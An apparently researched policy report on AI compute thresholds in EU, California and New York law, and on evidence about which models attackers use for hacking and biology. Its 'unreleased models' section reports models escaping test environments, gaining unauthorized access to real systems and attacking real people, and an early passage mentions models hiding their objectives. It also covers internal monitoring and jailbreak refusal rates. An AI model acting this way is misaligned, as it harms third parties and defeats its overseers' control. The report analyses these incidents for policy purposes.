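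More money may not buy proportionally more safety in any case. Anthropic warns in its filing that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. It also warns that it may become less able to measure its models' alignment as they get better at hiding their objectives.

Anthropic could make the commercial case much easier to judge by publishing quarterly figures for the computing power and staff it devotes to safety. A shift to cheaper models would directly threaten safety research if those figures rose and fell with revenue, but it would matter much less than the commercial case implies if they had stayed flat while revenue grew twelvefold in 2025.

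## What the share means for rules based on training compute

When work moves to cheaper models, laws written for the most powerful models may no longer cover it. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, to decide which models are subject to the heaviest safety duties. In late November 2026, models above the EU's threshold probably handled between a fifth and three fifths of the tokens on OpenRouter, and models above California's probably handled no more than about a fifth. These shares are a problem only if the models below the thresholds are also dangerous.

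### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is open-source. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

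The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the 10^25 presumption unchanged. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but few buyers still use models that old.

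A developer whose model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold can still seek exemption from the duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let it argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. This argument gets easier for any given model as the frontier advances, because the Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. The developer can't use its safeguards as grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

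California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases the model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

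New York's RAISE Act now follows California's law. The original version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that adopted California's definition of a covered model. The amendment also adopted the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York kept some provisions of its own, including a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

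| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | all developers above the threshold | those above it with revenue over $500 million | those above it with revenue over $500 million |
| Can a regulator add a model below the threshold? | yes | no | no |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
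| Status in December 2026 | enforceable since August | in force since January | takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could still override all the state laws. A House draft from June would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

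### Estimating a model's training compute

For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

N is the number of active parameters, those the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for making a prediction, and about four are for working backward to correct the parameters.

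DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so

C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

The result depends on which parameters one counts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion in total, and using that number would give 6.0 × 10^25, well above the EU's threshold. The Commission's guidelines use total parameters in this formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other models, active parameters come closer to the number of operations the chips perform.

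The table applies the formula to four open-weight models. The first three rows use the developers' published figures. The estimate for Kimi K3 assumes that it uses the same fraction of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3 (5.5%) and that it was trained on 20 trillion tokens.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
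| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 154 billion (assumed) | 20 trillion (assumed) | 1.9 × 10^25 |

By this estimate, K3 is above the EU's threshold and far below California's. If it had been trained on half as many tokens, it would be just under the EU's threshold.

The formula covers only the main training run. The EU also counts later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. It doesn't count safety testing or failed experiments. Developers' estimates only need to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report just under 10^25 for a model that took 1.3 × 10^25.

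Developers can also calculate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip performs at most 989 trillion operations a second, and about half that in practice. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 5.6 million chip-hours, or about 23 days on 10,000 chips. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the chips needed to train a model cost about $11 million at the EU's threshold and about $112 million at California's.

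### How much use the thresholds cover

Leading closed developers generally don't publish their training compute, so any estimate of coverage depends on assumptions about which models are above each threshold. The table gives the share of OpenRouter's tokens covered under four assumptions. The first row uses Selland's price bands from August and September 2026. The other rows use OpenRouter's totals for the last full week of November, when open-weight models handled 78% of tokens.

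| Models assumed to be above the threshold | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Only those priced at $5 or more per million tokens | 3–11% |
| All closed models | 22% |
| All models except DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% |
| All models | 100% |

For California's threshold, the answer probably lies between the first two rows. An open model would need very heavy training to reach 10^26. Even K3 would need about 108 trillion tokens, if the assumption about its active parameters is right. Some closed models are probably below 10^26 too, especially very cheap ones like GPT-6 Luna.

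The share of tokens handled by models above the EU's threshold probably lies between the figures in the second and third rows. It depends most on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which handled about 43% of tokens that week. If that model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would need about 56 billion active parameters to pass 10^25 FLOP, about 50% more than DeepSeek-V3 has. That seems unlikely for a model DeepSeek sells so cheaply, but if it did pass the threshold, the share would be at least 65%.

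The thresholds cover much more of the spending than of the use, because closed models still receive nearly three quarters of the money on OpenRouter. They probably also cover more of the whole market than of OpenRouter, because its records leave out ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, which run on closed models. But OpenRouter's customers are all over the world, so some of the use in the table has no connection with Europe or California.

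### Coverage of use and coverage of risk

A threshold that covers 10% of use could cover nearly all of the danger or very little of it. Suppose models above the threshold handle a share u of all tokens, and that an average token on those models causes k times as much expected harm as one on other models. The share of total harm that comes from covered models is then

coverage of risk = uk / (uk + 1 − u)

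This has the same form as the formula for the frontier share of spending, with harm in place of price.

| Harm per token on covered models, relative to others (k) | Coverage of risk if u = 10% | Coverage of risk if u = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 times | 92% | 99% |
| 10 times | 53% | 91% |
| equal | 10% | 50% |
| one fifth | 2% | 17% |

If only the largest models can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, k is very large, and the law's low coverage of use is not a flaw, because lawmakers meant to leave uses like translation and customer support alone. If cheaper models have the same dangerous abilities, k is close to 1 and the law misses most of the harm. k could even fall below 1, because developers of closed models can watch for misuse and block it, while nobody can do that for a copy of an open model on a private computer.

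k also changes over time, because cheaper models tend to catch up within months. Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model above the threshold, that models below it gain the same ability six months later, and that covered models then account for 10% of its misuse. If the amount of misuse is constant, the threshold covers all of it for six months and a tenth of it for the next eighteen, or about a third over the two years. The first six months may still be worth a lot, for example if software companies use them to fix the flaws that such a model can find.

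Some risks don't depend on customers. A developer could lose control of a model, or thieves could steal it, before anyone has paid to use it. For these risks, the share of traffic above a threshold is irrelevant, and rules that apply to a few very large training runs may cover most of the danger. California's summaries of internal risks are meant to address such risks. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act may also cover models a company never releases.

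### The case for counting compute

The main advantage of basing rules on training compute is that developers can estimate it before a large training run, because they have to reserve chips and data in advance. The EU expects them to make this estimate, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission can therefore start asking questions before anyone can test or use the model.

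Compute is also a single number that combines the size of the model with the amount of training data. Two engineers who calculate it honestly should get similar answers, but they are much less likely to agree on whether a model is "dangerous". The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but considers a compute threshold the most suitable way at present to decide which models count as general-purpose.

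A compute threshold also spares small developers. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to learn about serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". If testing and reporting cost $2 million, for example, they would add about 2% to the cost of training a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but about 18% at the EU's threshold of 10^25. This is one reason the same duties are harder to justify at the lower threshold.

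California's duties are also light, since they mostly require developers to publish information and follow their own plans. The American Enterprise Institute's report argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. When the duties are this light, covering a few harmless models by mistake does little damage. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, and most objections to compute thresholds are about that risk.

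### Cheaper training

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, used less than a tenth of the compute and did better on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison. Yet only Llama is above the EU's threshold. The gap between the two models exaggerates the usual pace of progress, because Llama's dense design required a lot of compute even by the standards of the time.

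If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the time until it is ten times lower is

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

An ability that first took 10^26 FLOP of training would take 10^25 after about two years if g = 3, or after one year if g = 10. The fall in the price of using models isn't a good guide to g, since it also reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

Regulators can lower a threshold, but they are under pressure to raise it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on local companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, by April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law but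 hadn't committed to doing so.

Both complaints are reasonable. Compute gets cheaper every year, so more and more ordinary models pass any fixed threshold, while the models below it become more capable. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would free many small developers from its duties, but it would probably also exempt strong open models such as Kimi K3. A threshold lowered over time to track a fixed level of ability would eventually cover almost every developer.

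Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds work best as an early warning. A new dangerous ability will probably still appear first in one of the largest models, even if smaller ones acquire it later. This justifies testing and reporting on the largest models, but not treating smaller ones as safe. In SB 53, California's legislators warned that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology is to advise on redefining the bill's scope, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

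### Distillation

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model gains some of the larger model's ability, and training it takes less compute than training the larger model did.

The EU's method leaves out most of that original cost. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens come from a larger model with 500 billion active parameters, and the developer keeps them private. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so this adds

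2 × (500 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP

The total is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. If the larger model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, including its training would raise the total to 5.4 × 10^25, far above the threshold. But the guidelines specifically exclude the larger model's training. SB 53 counts changes that a developer makes to an existing model, but it doesn't appear to count the training of a separate model whose outputs the developer used.

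Counting the larger model's training would also create problems. AI-written text is all over the internet, so nearly every new model learns from some of it. The Commission doesn't count the computation behind public AI-written data because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A rule could apply only to developers who deliberately collect another model's outputs on a large scale, but regulators would have to prove that a developer had done so.

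The developer of the larger model can make distillation harder by limiting how much text one customer can collect and watching for suspicious patterns. These measures don't work when the larger model is open, because anyone can run it privately. The EU's power to designate a model by its capabilities is a better safeguard, as long as someone tests the smaller model.

### More computation at the time of use

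Training compute also doesn't account for what happens after training. A weaker model can compensate by reasoning at greater length, using tools or trying a task many times. Suppose a model below the threshold finds a working way into a computer system in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts, which would cost $45 at $1 per attempt.

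Letting a model keep trying works only if the user can recognize success. An attacker can run each program the model writes on a test computer and see whether it breaks in. Instructions for making a pathogen are much harder to check, because a mistake may appear only after weeks of laboratory work. Training compute is therefore probably a worse guide to danger in cybersecurity than in biology.

The research firm Omdia estimates that the number of parameters in frontier models has grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, while agents increasingly get their performance from tools, according to Cyprus Mail. Training compute can still grow without more parameters, since developers can train on more data. But if tools account for more of the progress, a threshold based on training compute will become less informative.

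Stronger models also benefit from extra computation, so the largest ones may keep their lead. But a model that can do something dangerous is a risk to public safety even if another model does it better. Tests should therefore let models use tools and make many attempts, as an attacker would.

### Foreign and downloadable models

Chinese developers make most of the open-weight models that handle much of the gateways' traffic. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer, wherever it is based, that puts a model on the European market, and foreign developers have to appoint a representative in the EU. If a developer refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it or restrict the model, but it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

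People who modify an open model mostly escape the rules as well. Under the guidelines, they take on a developer's duties if they use more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May. For Kimi K3, by the estimate above, a third would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice what DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. Removing K3's safeguards would normally take only a tiny fraction of that compute.

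This objection applies to any law aimed at developers, so it isn't a reason to prefer some other threshold. A capability threshold wouldn't let governments recall a downloaded model either. Governments could instead regulate the companies that host open models. That would cover a lot of use, because most customers of the largest open models rent access to them. It wouldn't stop a criminal group or a foreign government that runs a model on its own machines.

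### Rules based on other measures

Lawmakers have three main alternatives to training compute, and they can combine them.

| What brings a model under the law | When regulators can know | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | before training | capable models that took little compute |
| Results of capability tests | once there is a model to test | abilities that the testers fail to find |
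| Developer's revenue | at any time | new developers with dangerous models |
| Number or type of users | after release | internal use and private copies |

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. But they are expensive, and a model may do badly only because the testers didn't try hard enough. The developer also has a reason not to test thoroughly if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties. Tests of a finished model come too late to prevent accidents during training, although a developer can also test unfinished versions.

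Revenue is easy to check and shows who can afford to comply, but it has little to do with a model's capabilities. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was about $390 million, so it would have had only the lighter duties if SB 53 had been in force in 2025, even though it was already one of the leading developers.

Rules based on deployment can follow actual use. The EU's AI Act already includes such a measure among its criteria for designating models, presuming that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A cheap model could therefore come under the systemic-risk rules because of its reach. But wide use doesn't by itself make a model dangerous, and most of what a popular cheap model does is harmless.

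A sensible combination would use compute to decide which models regulators look at first and capability tests to decide what their developers have to do. The EU's system already resembles this. But the EU doesn't require anyone to test models below the compute threshold, so a dangerous one could go unnoticed until someone misuses it.

Regulators could reduce that weakness by testing a few unusually capable or widely used models below the threshold each year. This needn't cost much, because use is so concentrated. Testing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone would have covered 43% of OpenRouter's tokens in late November. The results would also help regulators estimate k. If these models were far less dangerous than those above the threshold, the threshold's low coverage of use would be acceptable. If they had nearly the same dangerous abilities, regulators would have good reason to designate them or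 lower the threshold.

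## Where dangerous AI capability is used

How much danger a compute threshold covers depends on which models people use to do harm. In the AI-assisted attacks that British officials described in November 2026, attackers exploited known weaknesses using cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most dangerous abilities still appear first in frontier models, whose developers can use them before anyone else. In British government hacking tests, open-weight models have recently matched frontier models four to seven months later.

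### Why shares of ordinary use say little about danger

Traffic shares can't show which models attackers prefer. If one in a million of OpenRouter's 209 billion requests in the year to November 2026 was part of an attack, attackers sent 209,000 requests. Moving all of those from frontier models to cheaper ones would lower the frontier share of requests by 0.0001 percentage points.

Harm also varies far more from case to case than ordinary use does.

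expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Ten thousand fraud attempts, each with a 1% chance of taking $2,000, have an expected cost of $200,000. A single attack with a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion outage has an expected cost of $10 million, fifty times as much.

Attackers, like ordinary buyers, can use a frontier model when a weaker one would do. The harm a particular model adds is therefore the harm attackers do with it minus what they could have done without it. Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time with a frontier model, 25% with the best open-weight model and 5% with no AI. AI adds 25 percentage points, but the frontier model accounts for only five of them. If its developer blocked every attacker and they all switched to the open-weight model, successful attacks would fall by only a sixth.

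### What labs see on their own services

In fall 2025, Anthropic reported the best-known case of misuse, which Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. According to agentlab-fun.pages.dev's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Claude automated 80% to 90% of the operations. If human time was the limit, the same team could have run five to ten times as many operations with Claude as without it. That would be a large increase in scale, but it doesn't show that Claude could do anything the team couldn't.

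Anthropic's later data cover less skilled attackers too. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed the company's first year of threat reports, considers the change in who can carry out attacks more important than the number of attacks. Anthropic found evidence consistent with AI raising attackers it would once have classed as unsophisticated or opportunistic to the technical level of far more capable ones.

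The evidence is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it. Anthropic can see what someone does with Claude, but not what the same person would have managed with a downloaded model or ordinary hacking tools. In the case behind Fable 5's suspension, for example, other models could write the same exploit code.

What customers can do with a frontier model also depends on its safeguards. A security researcher's blog, ai.rud.is (2026), points out that Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 have identical weights. *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) describes this as separating access and safety controls from the model. A compute threshold would treat the two products the same, though Mythos 5 is much more useful to an attacker.

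OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate would still be weak protection by itself. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 of them would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts are easy to notice, and OpenAI now considers more context from other conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

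### Cheap models and resold access

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen what it calls a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Its November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, attributes the attacks to "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security teams use to test defenses and that attackers have adopted. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the officials as saying that attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The damage ranged from outages to compromised systems.

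Attackers may still be using frontier models through resellers. The NCSC doesn't say how many attacks used resold access and how many used open models.

The evidence that such attacks need little top-tier ability is stronger. The agency says that none of the weaknesses are new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also reports its view that the agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The agents work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. Attacks that aren't novel can still be serious, since one framework was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

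The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Its analyst Eric Loui told a conference in November that older open models with weak safeguards, such as DeepSeek's, worked well enough for many of them. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw of a familiar kind. The software around the model seems to have supplied much of the skill. Booz Allen likewise argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, because the threat comes from the model together with its tools and the freedom it has to act. (Booz Allen is a government contractor, and its report calls for faster work on AI for both attack and defense.)

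Cost helps explain why many attackers don't need the best model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the list-price cost of one long attempt on a simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A budget of $1,000 would buy 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. If Opus got into 20% of targets and DeepSeek into 1%, the attacker would expect about two successes with Opus and eight with DeepSeek. These success rates are invented, but they show why a criminal who will accept any victim may prefer a cheaper, weaker model, while a spy who wants to get into one well-defended ministry has reason to pay for a stronger one.

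### How frontier and open-weight models compare on hacking tests

AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, set at four levels of difficulty from technical novice to expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a leading model on cyber even when it came out.

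AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because there are fewer networks than short tasks, and a model may stall from poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. AISI also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models, since it didn't tune anything to improve their performance. In 2025 it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

Other estimates from 2026 are similar. The lag is 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5 according to agentlab-fun.pages.dev, and Barry's estimate of six to seven months is for GLM-5.3. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, June 2026) reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. The companies tested particular skills, so their results don't contradict AISI's finding that the model stalls in a long attack.

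Frontier models improved sharply in the fall. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges (Sol's was 14%), 30% on medium ones (15%) and 39% on hard ones (17%). Neither model solved any challenges at the highest difficulty level. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

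On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, and Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

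A week later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, had matched Mythos 5 on three other new networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Mythos 5 came out in June, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed about five months later, in early November.

| Evaluator and date in 2026 | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (open) level with closed models from 4 months earlier |
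| AISI, July | 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from just under 7 months earlier |
| Irregular, September | real software and hardware, hard level | GPT-6 Astra 39%, GPT-5.6 Sol 17% |
| AISI, December | Zero Energy | both Astra models succeed in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |
| AISI, December | three better-secured networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) level with Mythos 5 from June |

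GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model will match it between January and April 2027. AISI warned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made in the spring, but K3.1 Pro has since repeated at least part of them.

AISI disabled the Astra models' cyber safeguards for its test, so the results measure what the models can do without them, not what customers can do with the models. For an open model, the two are nearly the same, because anyone who runs it privately can remove its safeguards. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2 helps develop exploits even with its safeguards in place. An attacker therefore chooses between a frontier model that refuses most harmful requests and an open one that is months behind but refuses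 few or none. The open model may already be more useful for many attacks.

Better test scores don't translate directly into more real attacks, either. In June, Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models. They concluded that the jump in the models' ability to write exploits was real, and that it put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. They couldn't tell whether the models had also become much better at finding flaws in real software, because Anthropic's partners had reported many more flaws but had also spent much more on looking.

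### Biological risk

There is less public evidence on biology. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, had found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. In the tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

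Evaluators can test hacking ability by having a model carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. They can't responsibly do the same with a pathogen, so biology tests mostly measure knowledge and planning. Someone who gets good answers from a model may still fail in the laboratory, and a model that gives slightly worse answers may be just as useful to a trained biologist. A lag of a few months between models on these tests is therefore weak evidence about the lag in how dangerous they are.

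Past incidents are also a poor guide to harm that is rare and severe. If nothing happens in n years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n events a year, at 95% confidence. Three years without an AI-assisted biological attack would be compatible with a rate of about one a year. Officials can track the number of cyberattacks and adjust, but for biological attacks they have to rely on tests and act before there is a record of incidents.

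### Unreleased models and tests that went wrong

A lab has a new model for weeks or months before customers do. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had a "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower, at "High". None of Astra's use at that stage appeared in any gateway's traffic records.

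Inside a lab, the danger can come from an employee, a thief or the model itself. OpenAI says it monitors everything Astra does internally, including its written reasoning, and that a model has to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. Anthropic's coverage was less complete in August, when its after-the-fact monitoring didn't yet include all employees or all use on sensitive computing clusters, according to its risk report, as cited by ai.rud.is.

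The clearest examples of harm in this setting come from tests that went wrong. In July, according to Booz Allen, a model under test found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that Astra wasn't involved. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It had disclosed a fourth by September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The paper attributes the incidents to a configuration mistake that connected the models to the internet, although testers had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no evidence in the four cases that the models had tried to hide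 their actions.

AISI also had an incident in which, in a small number of test runs, agents went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around October 1, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

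AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) suggests that labeling more clearly what is real and what is simulated would not be enough to prevent such attacks. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model, Claude Mythos 5, that the target was a real and unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behavior may not carry over to real work.

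These incidents are few, and AISI says its own caused no harm. They also happened in tests where models were asked to hack, often with safeguards off, so they don't show how often a model would attack someone during ordinary work. But they happened without a malicious user or any customers. A release pause like Anthropic's in November wouldn't have prevented them, because the models would still have been running inside the labs.

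### What polls of the public can detect

Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, and again in September. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* found no detectable increase. If AI had already made attacks on ordinary people much more common, the surveys should have shown it.

*Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) reports that few scam victims tell the federal government or local police, so a rise in scams might show up in a survey but not in official figures. Ipsos recruits its survey panel by sampling addresses at random, which makes the results more representative than those of a survey anyone can join.

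"No detectable increase" still leaves room for a large one. An earlier poll in the series, described in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), had 2,021 respondents. If the two cyber polls each had about 2,000 and a share p reported an incident in the first, the smallest increase they would have an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ 2,000)

If p is 10%, that is about 2.7 percentage points, or roughly 7 million American adults. If p is 17%, the share who said in Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) that they had lost money to a scam or cyberattack, it is 3.3 points. Weighting the answers to match the population makes polls somewhat less sensitive than this.

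The second poll probably also came too early to capture much of the marked rise that the NCSC dates from September. A poll of adults measures harm that people notice, but many attacks hit organizations. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about three quarters of them were linked to states. An American poll would miss similar attacks in the United States unless they disrupted daily life. The polls are fair evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on individuals during the summer, but they provide almost no evidence about espionage or rare disasters.

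### Detection bias

Each kind of record overrepresents some cases. Labs monitor their own services, so their reports cover only their own models. Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being seen. If so, Anthropic's data understate what the most capable attackers do.

This bias can be very large. Suppose a share s of all misuse takes place on frontier services, which detect a fraction a of it, and that investigators trace a fraction b of the rest to a particular model. The frontier share of recorded cases is then

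sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

If 50% of misuse on frontier services is recorded, but only 5% of misuse elsewhere, frontier services would account for 91% of recorded cases when they host half of all misuse, and 71% when they host a fifth. A lab that improves its monitoring will also report more misuse, even if its customers behave no worse.

The NCSC's evidence has a different bias because it comes from victims rather than users. Organizations report only the attacks they notice, and the agency says that the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. A patient attacker with a frontier model may go unnoticed. The NCSC's account could therefore overstate the role of cheap models, just as lab reports overstate the role of frontier models.

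Investigators could reduce both biases by recording which model an attacker used whenever they recover the attacker's files. The companies that host open models could also look for misuse in the records that rented models leave, which may be going unexamined.

### Which safeguards reach which setting

| Where the capability is | What can reach it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public frontier services | filters, account monitoring, vetted access to the least restricted versions | resold access, users who move to another model |
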